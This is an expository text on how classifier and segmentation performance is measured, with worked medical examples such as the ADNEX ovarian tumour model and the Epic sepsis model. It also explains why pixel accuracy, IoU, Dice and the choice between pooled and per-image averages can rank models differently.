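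The clearest gains from rebalancing deep networks come from doing it after the network has learned its features. Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on ImageNet-LT, a set of 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each, then retrained only its last layer on batches with equal numbers of images from each class. Overall accuracy rose from 44.4% to 49.6%. On classes with at most 20 training images it rose from 7.7% to 27.4%, and on classes with more than 100 it fell from 65.9% to 61.8%. Rescaling the last layer's weights without retraining it gave an overall accuracy of 49.4%, so most of the gain came from changing the decision rule.

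The ImageNet-LT test set has the same number of images for every class, so accuracy on it equals balanced accuracy. If the classes appeared in practice in the same proportions as in the training set, most images would belong to the common classes, and the retrained network could well make more mistakes than the original.

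## Calibration, costs and net benefit, 2006 to 2026

Balancing the training data can raise F1 and recall while making the predicted risks many times too high. Many medical statisticians consider this a bad trade, because doctors and patients act on the risks. A woman with an ovarian tumour may choose a different operation if her risk of cancer is 20% rather than 5%. These statisticians judge a model first on whether its probabilities are right, and then on whether decisions based on them do more good than harm.

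Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) set out this view in detail in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The Lancet Digital Health published the final version in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, which they tested on 894 women, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. The classes are nearly equal in size, so class imbalance cannot explain how the scores behave on these data.

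### Calibration plots

A calibration plot compares predicted risks with what happened. Van Calster and colleagues sorted the women by predicted risk into ten equal-sized groups and plotted each group's average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of women who had cancer on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal mean the predicted risk matches the observed share, and points above it mean the predicted risk is too low. Almost the whole ADNEX curve lies above the diagonal.

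Several numbers summarise such a plot:

- The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of cancers by the sum of the predicted risks. ADNEX predicted about 353 cancers and there were 434, so the ratio is 1.23.
- The calibration intercept, the correction to the log-odds, is 0.81 for ADNEX. It multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and turns a reported risk of 10% into 20%.
- The calibration slope measures the spread of the predictions. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too close to the average. ADNEX has a slope of 0.93.
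- The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and observed share across the groups. For ADNEX it is 0.091, or nine percentage points.

Van Calster and colleagues prefer the calibration plot because an average gap does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, or for which patients.

A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. ADNEX ranks the women well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but the risks it predicts are too low. A model that gave all 894 women a risk of 49% would have a ratio of 1 and a calibration error of 0, but it would not help in choosing an operation.

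### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss both combine calibration and ranking. The Brier score averages the squared errors of the predictions, and log loss is cross-entropy computed on test data. If a model gives a patient a 30% risk and the disease is present, the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 and the log loss is −log(0.3) = 1.20. If the disease is absent, they are 0.09 and 0.36.

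A low Brier score means little for a rare class, because predicting the base rate π for every case scores π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% but 0.0099 at 1%. The scaled Brier score accounts for this by dividing the model's score by π(1 − π) and subtracting the result from 1. ADNEX has a Brier score of 0.133, against 0.250 for predicting the base rate, so its scaled score is 0.47.

Log loss differs most from the Brier score when predicted risks are close to 0 or 1. At a base rate of 1%, a model that gives every case a risk of exactly zero has a Brier score of 0.0100, almost the same as the 0.0099 for a model that gives every case a risk of 1%. But the first model's log loss is infinite, because it gave zero probability to the cases that turned out positive.

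Both scores are proper, meaning that no forecast can be expected to score better than the true probabilities. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a share q of similar cases is positive and the model gives them all a probability p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term does not depend on the model, and the second is zero only when p = q. Because the minimum is unique, the score is strictly proper. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "semi-proper" if a wrong model can score as well as the true probabilities but no better.

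### Why accuracy is not a proper score

Suppose 500 patients have a 5% risk of a disease and another 500 have a 30% risk. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. One model predicts the true risks, and another predicts 5% for everyone.

| | True risks | 5% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 500 | 0 |
| True positives | 150 | 0 |
| False positives | 350 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 82.5% |
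| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.405 | 0.567 |

The wrong model is 20 points more accurate, so accuracy is not proper at this threshold. A threshold of 10% makes sense only if a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but accuracy counts the two errors equally. At a threshold of 50%, both models would treat nobody and have the same accuracy, and no model can be expected to beat the true probabilities on accuracy.

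Van Calster and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of 2,000 data sets with a base rate of 30%. They compared the true probabilities with ten distorted versions at a threshold of 10%. One distortion doubled each log-odds and subtracted 1, which made most of the risks far too low. This distortion raised accuracy from 0.408 to 0.708, F1 from 0.500 to 0.551 and MCC from 0.190 to 0.338. The Brier score worsened from 0.177 to 0.212, slightly worse than predicting the base rate for everyone.

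They also report that balanced accuracy, Youden's J and F1 are semi-proper when the threshold equals the base rate. This is only approximately true for F1, whose best threshold is half the best achievable F1. In the simulation that threshold was about 0.28, which happened to be close to the base rate of 0.30.

### Deriving net benefit

A proper score measures the quality of the probabilities, but a hospital also needs to know whether using the model is better than not using it. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) proposed a way to find out using only the model's test data.

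The method starts from the threshold t, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the harm of treating someone who does not. By the cost rule for thresholds, t = H / (B + H), and therefore

H / B = t / (1 − t).

Peirce's 1884 profit formula puts the average gain across N patients at (TP × B − FP × H) / N. Dividing by B leaves

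net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* gives the same derivation from Peirce. The advance in 2006 was to calculate the ratio of harm to benefit from the threshold, so nobody has to measure either directly. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive subtracts a ninth of what a true positive adds. At 50% the weights are equal, and net benefit becomes (TP − FP)/N, which is the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of never flagging anyone.

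The people who make the decision set the threshold. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, so the doctor's threshold is 10%. A treatment's benefits and harms can also determine the threshold. If a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, its benefit equals its harm at a 10% risk of heart attack. If it prevents a fifth of heart attacks, they are equal at a 5% risk.

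### Reading a decision curve

Doctors disagree about thresholds, so a decision curve plots net benefit across the range they consider reasonable. It also includes lines for two strategies that need no model. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0. The line for treating everybody starts at the base rate when the threshold is 0, falls as the threshold rises, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate. A model is worth using at the thresholds where its curve is above both lines.

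Vickers and colleagues imagine a group of men with raised levels of a blood marker, 10% of whom have dangerous prostate cancer. A second test has a recall of 40% and a specificity of 90%.

| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy after a positive test | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.018 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, a net benefit of 0.030 is equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. This yes-or-no test can change the decision only at thresholds between 6.9% and 31%, because 6.9% of men who test negative have the cancer, as do 31% of those who test positive. A man who would accept a biopsy at a risk below 6.9% should have one even after a negative result, and one who would accept it only at a risk above 31% should not have one even after a positive result.

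When doctors already treat everyone, the gain in net benefit is easier to understand as the number of treatments avoided. At the 10% threshold, using the test is equivalent to doing 27 fewer biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers. For a prediction model in the same example, with an AUROC of 0.79, Vickers and colleagues give about 40 fewer. The model's net benefit curve is the highest except at thresholds below 2% or 3%.

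Net benefit falls when the risks are wrong, even if the ranking is good. Dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves AUROC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it is 4% and refuse a biopsy. A 2023 paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, cites a comparison of two published prostate models. One had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was partly miscalibrated, and neither fact is enough to decide which one a clinic should use.

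### Which of 32 measures passed

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two criteria. A measure had to be at least semi-proper, and it had to be either purely statistical or a measure of decisions that properly accounts for the costs of errors.

| What it measures | Met both criteria | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC, partial AUROC |
| Calibration | all six measures | none |
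| Overall quality of the probabilities | Brier score, log loss and five related scores | discrimination slope, mean absolute error |
| Yes-or-no decisions at a threshold | none | accuracy, balanced accuracy, J, kappa, F1, MCC, diagnostic odds ratio, recall, specificity, precision, negative predictive value |
| Usefulness for decisions | net benefit, standardised net benefit, expected cost | none |

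Seventeen measures met both criteria and 14 met one. F1 met neither, because it is improper at most thresholds and leaves out true negatives without a justification based on misclassification costs. AUPRC and partial AUROC failed the second criterion for a similar reason, because they weight some errors more than others but don't base the weights on the harm those errors do.

For medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, the guidance recommends AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks in each outcome group. Researchers may add recall with specificity, or precision with negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who don't have the outcome), as descriptive measures. Van Calster and colleagues think class imbalance gets too much attention, because a base rate describes a population, while the harm from errors depends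 on the decision. Other methodologists partly agree. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for assessing medical prediction models, describes corrections for imbalance as often wrongly used.

Some measures meet the criteria but can still miss errors in the predicted risks. AUROC is one of them because it is only semi-proper. Dividing all of ADNEX's risks by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, so the guidance pairs AUROC with a calibration plot. The guidance does not cover tasks such as finding lesions in images, where it is unclear what counts as a true negative.

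### How recalibration improved ADNEX and lowered its accuracy

Guidelines often recommend extensive surgery when the risk of malignancy is at least 10%. At that threshold ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women: 414 with cancer and 164 without. It missed 20 cancers and correctly left 296 women unflagged. Its accuracy is (414 + 296) / 894 = 0.79, and its net benefit is

414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443.

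Extensive surgery for everyone would have a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary extensive operation without missing any more cancers.

Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the predicted risks, which were too low, by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's log-odds. This changes each woman's predicted risk but keeps the women in the same order.

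| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positives / false positives | 414 / 164 | 427 / 269 |
| False negatives / true negatives | 20 / 296 | 7 / 191 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| MCC | 0.625 | 0.480 |

The higher risks moved 118 more women above the 10% threshold. Thirteen of them (11%) had cancer, so by the doctors' own rule these women should have been above it. Accuracy fell, because it counts 13 better decisions and 105 worse ones. Net benefit gives each of the 13 nine times the weight of each of the 105, which produces a small gain. F1, MCC and balanced accuracy also fell, because none of them gives a missed cancer nine times the weight of an unnecessary operation. When one error is much more harmful than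 the other, these scores can mislead even if the classes are balanced.

The evidence that recalibration improves predicted risks is stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions. Net benefit rose by the equivalent of 1.3 cancers among 894 women, far less than the uncertainty in the data. The correction was also fitted and tested on the same women, so calibration was certain to improve.

### Expected cost

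Expected cost adds up the harm of both kinds of error. If a missed cancer counts as 9 units of harm and an unnecessary extensive operation as 1, the expected cost of ADNEX at the 10% threshold is (20 × 9 + 164) / 894 = 0.385 per woman, and that of the recalibrated version is 0.371. At this threshold, net benefit equals the base rate minus a ninth of the expected cost, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

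Researchers usually report expected cost at whichever threshold makes it lowest. For ADNEX the minimum is 0.355 both before recalibration, at a threshold of 6%, and after it, at 15%. Recalibration cannot change this minimum because it does not change the order in which the model ranks the women. The minimum therefore suits a hospital that will choose a cutoff from its own data, while net benefit at a fixed threshold suits doctors who take the reported risk at face value. Choosing a cutoff from data is also imprecise. With correct risks the best threshold should be 10%, but in this sample of 894 women it was 15%.

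### Comparing models when nobody knows the costs

Calculating net benefit requires a decision threshold, and a researcher comparing algorithms on public data may have no doctor to ask for one. Van Calster and colleagues accept that proper overall scores become more useful for choosing between models in that case. Flores and colleagues argue that these scores also measure the quality of decisions, averaged over users with different misclassification costs.

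The Brier score is twice the average loss when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely and a user with threshold c has a loss of c for a false positive and 1 − c for a miss. For example, suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk and the patient turns out to have the disease. Users with thresholds above 30% miss the case, and the rest have no loss. The average loss over all thresholds is 0.7²/2 = 0.245, half the squared error of 0.49.

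Log loss is the same kind of average but gives more weight to extreme thresholds. It gives thresholds between 1% and 10% slightly more weight than those between 10% and 50%, whereas the Brier score gives the lower range less than a quarter of the weight of the higher range. Log loss therefore suits rare diseases better, since doctors often act on low risks.

Flores and colleagues object to AUROC for this purpose because it averages over thresholds taken from the model's own scores, so the relative weight given to misses and false alarms depends on the model being judged. They credit this argument to the statistician David Hand. They recommend AUROC only for allocating a limited number of places, such as intensive-care beds, when that number may vary. Fewer than 15% of the conference papers they surveyed reported a proper score, and fewer than 5% of those from the International Conference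 on Machine Learning did.

Melissa Assel and colleagues criticised the Brier score in 2017 because it includes thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds. To calculate it, the user moves each prediction outside the range to the nearer end and computes the ordinary Brier score. Repeating this with the true outcomes in place of the predictions gives the score of a perfect model. The user subtracts this second score from the first and divides by the width of the range.

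They tested this on breast cancer, where recommended thresholds for preventive treatment run from 1.66% to 3%. They trained one of four models with an internal threshold of 2%. It had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score when only the recommended range counted, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. Restricting the range can therefore change which model scores best, though all four ranked patients poorly, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.61. The method assumes that a miss is equally harmful for every user, and it requires someone to choose the range.

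### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that scores patients for sepsis risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

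At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its recall was 33%, its specificity 83% and its precision 12%. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 93% for never raising an alert, but the more important comparison is the one a decision curve makes, with checking every patient or checking none. Sepsis occurred in 12.1% of flagged stays and 5.4% of the others. The alerts were therefore useful only to a doctor whose risk threshold for checking a patient lay between those figures. A doctor with a lower threshold would have done better to check everyone, and one with a higher threshold to ignore the alerts.

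Part of the gap with Epic's results came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own data. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

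| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The score threshold needed for the same recall differs so much between hospitals that one cannot use another's. Recall is also overstated, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and the study left out patients whose sepsis began then, up to 30% of cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower recall there from 60% to about 42%.

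By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

These figures are based on one decision per visit, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared counting by visit with counting by score on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 3.3% of them with sepsis.

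| | One result per stay | Repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The usual count uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. The usual count also leaves out false alarms that septic patients set off earlier in their stay. For the repeated count, Tuttle and colleagues went through the stay hour by hour, each time taking the highest score from the past two hours and checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

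Many hospitals silence further alerts for a while after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. They tested the general version of the model, without local tuning, and cite another hospital system where a locally tuned version reached an AUROC of 0.84 on repeated predictions.

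## From pixel accuracy to overlap scores in image segmentation, 2007 to 2015

The sepsis model looked much better when each hospital stay counted as one case than when each repeated prediction did. A similar question arises in image segmentation, because pixel accuracy treats every pixel as a separate case.

Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin report in *What is a good evaluation measure for semantic segmentation?* (2013) that background makes up 70–75% of all pixels in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. In medical images, the object of interest often fills a far smaller share of the image.

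### A small lesion in a large image

Suppose a scan of 512 by 512 pixels contains a lesion of 1,000 pixels, or 0.38% of the image. A blank mask labels every pixel as background. A second mask covers 800 of the lesion pixels and 700 background pixels.

| | Blank mask | Second mask |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 800 |
| False negatives | 1,000 | 200 |
| False positives | 0 | 700 |
| Pixel accuracy | 99.62% | 99.66% |
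| Pixel accuracy in a 1024 × 1024 image | 99.90% | 99.91% |
| IoU | 0 | 0.47 |
| Dice | 0 | 0.64 |

The second mask covers most of the lesion but gains only 0.04 points of accuracy over the blank mask, because it gets 900 pixels wrong instead of 1,000. If it had 1,000 false positives instead of 700, its accuracy would be lower than the blank mask's, although its IoU would still be 0.40.

Including more healthy tissue in the image raises both accuracies, while IoU and Dice stay the same because neither formula includes true negatives. Pixel accuracy therefore depends on how tightly the scan is cropped.

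### Blank masks and human observers on retinal images

The same effect appears in DRIVE, a set of 40 retinal photographs from a Dutch screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Trained observers marked the blood vessels by hand, with two sets of markings for each of the 20 test images. Soares, Leandro and colleagues (2006) report in *Retinal Vessel Segmentation Using the 2-D Morlet Wavelet and Supervised Classification* that vessels make up 12.7% of the pixels in the first set, which serves as the ground truth, so a mask that marks no vessels is 87.3% accurate.

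A human's accuracy is not much higher. According to *Retinal vessel segmentation based on Fully Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the second set of markings has an accuracy of 94.7%, a recall of 77.6% and a specificity of 97.3% against the first. These rates imply a Dice score of about 0.79 and an IoU of about 0.65, both of which are 0 for the blank mask.

The gap is smaller still on STARE, another set of retinal photographs. The first observer marked 10.4% of the pixels as vessel, so a blank mask has an accuracy of 89.6%, and the second observer has 93.5%. The second observer marked many thin vessels that the first left out, and each of those pixels counts as an error.

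The neural network in the 2018 paper had a higher mean accuracy than the second observer on both datasets and on a third. This doesn't show that it is better than a person at finding vessels, because the reference labels are one observer's judgment and the network was trained on labels of that kind. An algorithm can also have higher accuracy than the human while finding fewer vessels. *Retinal vessel segmentation by probing adaptive to lighting variations* (2020) includes one in its comparison with 95.4% accuracy and 74.2% recall.

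Accuracy also depends on the size of the scored area. The retina appears as a disc about 540 pixels across in a frame of 768 by 584, and the corners are black. Researchers often use a mask supplied with DRIVE to score only the disc, as *Overview of Deep Learning Methods for Retinal Vessel Segmentation* (2023) notes. Scoring the whole frame would raise the blank mask's accuracy from 87.3% to about 93.5% and the second observer's from 94.7% to about 97.3%.

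### Neighbouring pixels are not independent cases

Only 0.38% of the pixels in the lesion example belong to the lesion, but if the lesion is round, the pixel immediately to the right of a lesion pixel also belongs to the lesion about 96% of the time. Errors cluster too, so a model that misses one pixel of a small vessel usually misses the ones beside it.

A large number of pixels therefore doesn't guarantee a precise score. If the pixels in a DRIVE image were independent, the second observer's accuracy would vary between images with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, but the measured value is 0.0048, about ten times as large. By this measure, an image with about 229,000 scored pixels is worth roughly 2,200 independent ones. Part of the variation arises because some images are harder than others, but this also makes pixels from the same image alike. Error bars should therefore be based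 on differences between images or patients, and DRIVE has only 20 test images.

Correlation could also matter in training, because neighbouring pixels in a batch repeat much of the same information. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, tested this by leaving random pixels out of the loss and using more images per batch to compensate. Training took about as many steps as before, and each step took longer, so they trained on whole images.

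### How PASCAL VOC changed its score

PASCAL VOC was also an annual competition, held from 2005 to 2012. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, credits it with standardising how researchers score detection and segmentation. In 2007 the organisers added a trial segmentation contest, in which entrants labelled each pixel as one of twenty kinds of object, such as cars or chairs, or as background.

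The 2007 rules used average per-class accuracy, or recall, instead of overall pixel accuracy. For each class, the organisers divided the correctly labelled pixels by all pixels that truly belonged to the class, and then averaged the 21 results. Scoring each class separately kept the background from dominating the score and let people enter methods that handled only a few classes.

Per-class accuracy does not directly penalize false positives. A mask that labels every pixel "car" gets a perfect score for cars. Csurka and colleagues point out that a method can raise all twenty object scores by never predicting background, which lowers only the background score in the average.

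For example, suppose one method labels half of each object's pixels correctly, mistakes the rest for background, and gets 95% of the background right. Its average per-class accuracy is 52%. Another method finds 80% of each object's pixels but labels all the background as objects, and it averages 76%. If background covers 73% of the pixels and the object classes are equally common, with errors spread evenly among them, the first method has the higher mean IoU, 0.46 compared with 0.20.

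The 2007 results may also reflect this weakness. Only one team entered a method designed for segmentation, so the organisers turned the other entrants' object detections into masks by filling in the rectangles. One of these converted entries won. The organisers thought this was most likely because the segmentation method was unfinished, but filled rectangles also benefit from a score that only lightly penalises the extra background inside them.

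From 2008 the competition scored each class by IoU, the ratio Gilbert had used for tornado forecasts. Under IoU, a car mask that covers the whole image scores only the share of the image that cars occupy. The organisers already used IoU for detection, where a predicted box counted as correct only if its IoU with the true box exceeded 50%.

*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2015) describes two further rules. The organisers excluded from scoring a strip of pixels around each object's border, which annotators had marked as neither object nor background. They also did not score objects individually, so a method was not penalised for merging two overlapping cars into one region.

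### Four scores for one network

By 2014, papers on segmentation reported several scores side by side. Long and colleagues adapted whole-image classification networks to label every pixel and measured the results in four ways. For each class, let n be the number of correctly labelled pixels, t the number that truly belong to the class and p the number that the model assigns to it.

- Pixel accuracy is the sum of n over all classes divided by the total number of pixels.
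- Mean class accuracy is the average of n / t over the classes, as in the 2007 competition. With two classes it is the same as balanced accuracy.
- Mean IoU is the average of n / (t + p − n) over the classes.
- Frequency-weighted IoU also averages the IoUs, but weights each class by its share of the true pixels.

"Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation" (2015) tested its best network, FCN-8s, on 736 VOC images. About three quarters of the labeled pixels were background, so a mask that labels every pixel background would have a pixel accuracy of about 75% but a mean intersection over union of only about 4% across the 21 classes.

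| | FCN-8s | Blank mask |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 90.3% | 75% |
| Mean class accuracy | 75.9% | 4.8% |
| Mean IoU | 62.7% | 3.6% |
| Frequency-weighted IoU | 83.2% | 56% |

Pixel accuracy makes weak methods look adequate. The five older methods that Csurka and colleagues tested on VOC 2011 had pixel accuracies of 70.7% to 75.2%, about the same as a blank mask. Their mean IoUs were 25.4% to 28.1%, well above the blank mask's but much lower than the network's.

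The size of an improvement also depends on the score. Long and colleagues trained one version by adjusting only its last layer, and it reached 83.0% pixel accuracy and 45.4% mean IoU. FCN-8s was 7.3 points higher in pixel accuracy and 17.3 points higher in mean IoU.

Rebalancing the training data can raise mean class accuracy while lowering pixel accuracy. Long and colleagues list results for two versions of an earlier network by Farabet and colleagues on SIFT Flow, a set of outdoor scenes with 33 classes. The version trained on equal numbers of pixels per class had a mean class accuracy of 50.8% and a pixel accuracy of 72.3%. The version trained on the natural class proportions had 29.6% and 78.5%.

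Each score has its own baseline, as a task with two classes shows. In the lesion example, suppose a third mask marks a square of 100 by 100 pixels that contains the whole lesion.

| | Blank mask | Second mask | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Mean class accuracy | 50.0% | 89.9% | 98.3% |
| IoU of the lesion | 0 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Mean IoU, including background | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
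| Frequency-weighted IoU | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.962 |

The square has the highest mean class accuracy, although nine tenths of it is healthy tissue. Mean IoU ranks the masks sensibly, but a blank mask gets 0.50 because its background IoU is almost 1. A paper on a two-class task should therefore state whether its average includes the background.

Frequency-weighted IoU is worse than mean IoU for a rare class because it weights each class by its pixel count, so the background dominates the score, as it does in pixel accuracy. The blank mask scores 0.992, higher than the square. *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D Images* (Ulku and Akagündüz, 2021) nevertheless calls frequency-weighted IoU an improved version of mean IoU.

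### Converting IoU to Dice

Dice is F1 applied to pixels, so it converts to IoU in the same way, and the areas of the masks show why. The sizes of the predicted and true regions add up to their union plus their intersection, because the shared pixels count twice. Dice is therefore 2 × intersection / (union + intersection), and dividing top and bottom by the union gives

Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), and in reverse IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice).

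The lesion's IoU of 0.47 converts to a Dice score of 2 × 0.47 / 1.47 = 0.64. The two scores differ most, by 0.17, when IoU is about 0.41.

On a single image, Dice and IoU always rank masks in the same order, but their averages over several images can disagree. Suppose two models each segment two images:

| | IoU, image 1 | IoU, image 2 | Mean IoU | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
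| Model B | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Model B has the higher mean IoU, but model A has the higher mean Dice, because Dice rises faster with IoU at low values than at high ones. Raising IoU from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.18 to Dice, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.05. Very poor masks therefore pull down mean Dice more than excellent ones raise it. If two models have the same mean IoU, the more consistent one usually has the higher mean Dice.

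The formula therefore does not convert mean IoU to mean Dice. It gives a Dice of 0.68 for model B's mean IoU of 0.51, but the actual mean Dice is 0.57.

### Pooling pixels or averaging over images

For each class, VOC added up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over the whole test set and calculated one IoU from the totals. The alternative is to calculate an IoU for each image and average the results.

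Suppose the test set contains the image with the 1,000-pixel lesion and a second image with a 30,000-pixel lesion. In the second image, a model finds 27,000 of the lesion's pixels and has 3,000 false positives.

| | Pooled IoU | Average over the two images |
|---|---|---|
| Small lesion partly found (IoU 0.47) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Small lesion missed entirely | 0.79 | 0.41 |

Missing the small lesion entirely lowers the pooled score by less than one point but the average by 24 points. Pooling suits tasks where total area matters, such as measuring forest cover, while averaging suits medical work because each patient's lesion matters, whatever its size.

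Csurka and colleagues argued for scoring each image separately and averaging the results. Besides the bias towards large objects, they noted that a pooled score cannot distinguish a model that is mediocre on every image from one that is excellent on some and terrible on others. With a score for each image, researchers can also test whether a difference between models is statistically significant.

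One comparison on VOC 2011 tested two methods that first cut the image into small regions of similar colour. The first method labelled each region separately, and the second also encouraged similar pixels in distant parts of the image to share a label. The first had the higher pooled IoU (28.1% against 27.3%), but the second had the higher average IoU per image (41.5% against 40.9%). The second did better on 49% of the images, and a paired test of the per-image scores fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), so neither method was clearly better.

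The averages over images are much higher than the pooled scores because they give the background more weight. Csurka and colleagues averaged only over classes present in the image or in the prediction. Many photographs contain one or two kinds of object, and in those the easy background class makes up a half or a third of the image's score, compared with one twenty-first of the pooled score. Figures from the two procedures are therefore not comparable.

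Csurka and colleagues also asked 14 people to rank four masks for each of 48 images. IoU put a pair of masks in the same order as the average person 71% of the time. They had chosen images on which IoU and a contour accuracy score ranked the masks differently, so agreement may be higher on ordinary images. In a preliminary trial, people could not meaningfully rank masks that were all very poor.

A decade later, Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) trained 15 networks on 12 data sets and compared the two procedures in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*. DeepLabV3 and UNet differed most clearly on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. DeepLabV3 takes in a wide area around each pixel, which helps with large objects, while UNet combines coarse and fine detail, which helps with small ones.

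| IoU on Cityscapes | DeepLabV3 | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks, pooled | 81.5% | 65.6% |
| Trucks, averaged over images | 53.9% | 53.0% |
| All classes, pooled | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| All classes, averaged over images | 75.3% | 75.4% |

UNet performs badly on trucks close to the camera, which contribute most of the truck pixels, and about as well as DeepLabV3 on other trucks. All 15 networks ranked in nearly the same order under the different averages, but changing the average shows where a network fails. On PASCAL Context, a version of VOC with more classes, every network scored zero on the worst 1% of images for each class.

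Averaging over images also requires a rule for images that do not contain the class. Csurka and colleagues give a class a score of 0 if the model predicts it where it is absent. Wang and colleagues leave an absent class out of that image's average, except in tasks with a single foreground class, where a false detection scores 0. In such a task, a healthy scan with one pixel wrongly labeled as lesion scores the same as a scan whose lesion is missed completely.

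### What benchmarks report

Pooled mean IoU became the usual score for labelling every pixel. Wang and colleagues list Cityscapes, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff among the many data sets that adopted it, and found that recent studies seldom reported averages over images. Ulku and Akagündüz found in their survey that the most popular challenges used versions of IoU and average precision, which counts whole objects and uses overlap to decide whether each one is found. Medical studies more often report Dice, usually averaged over scans or patients.

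Some benchmarks do not use pooling. The *2017 Robotic Instrument Segmentation Challenge* (2019), on videos of surgery, calculated mean IoU for each frame from the classes present in it, then averaged over frames. It left out frames that contained none of the classes being scored, so a model was not penalized for marking an instrument in such a frame.

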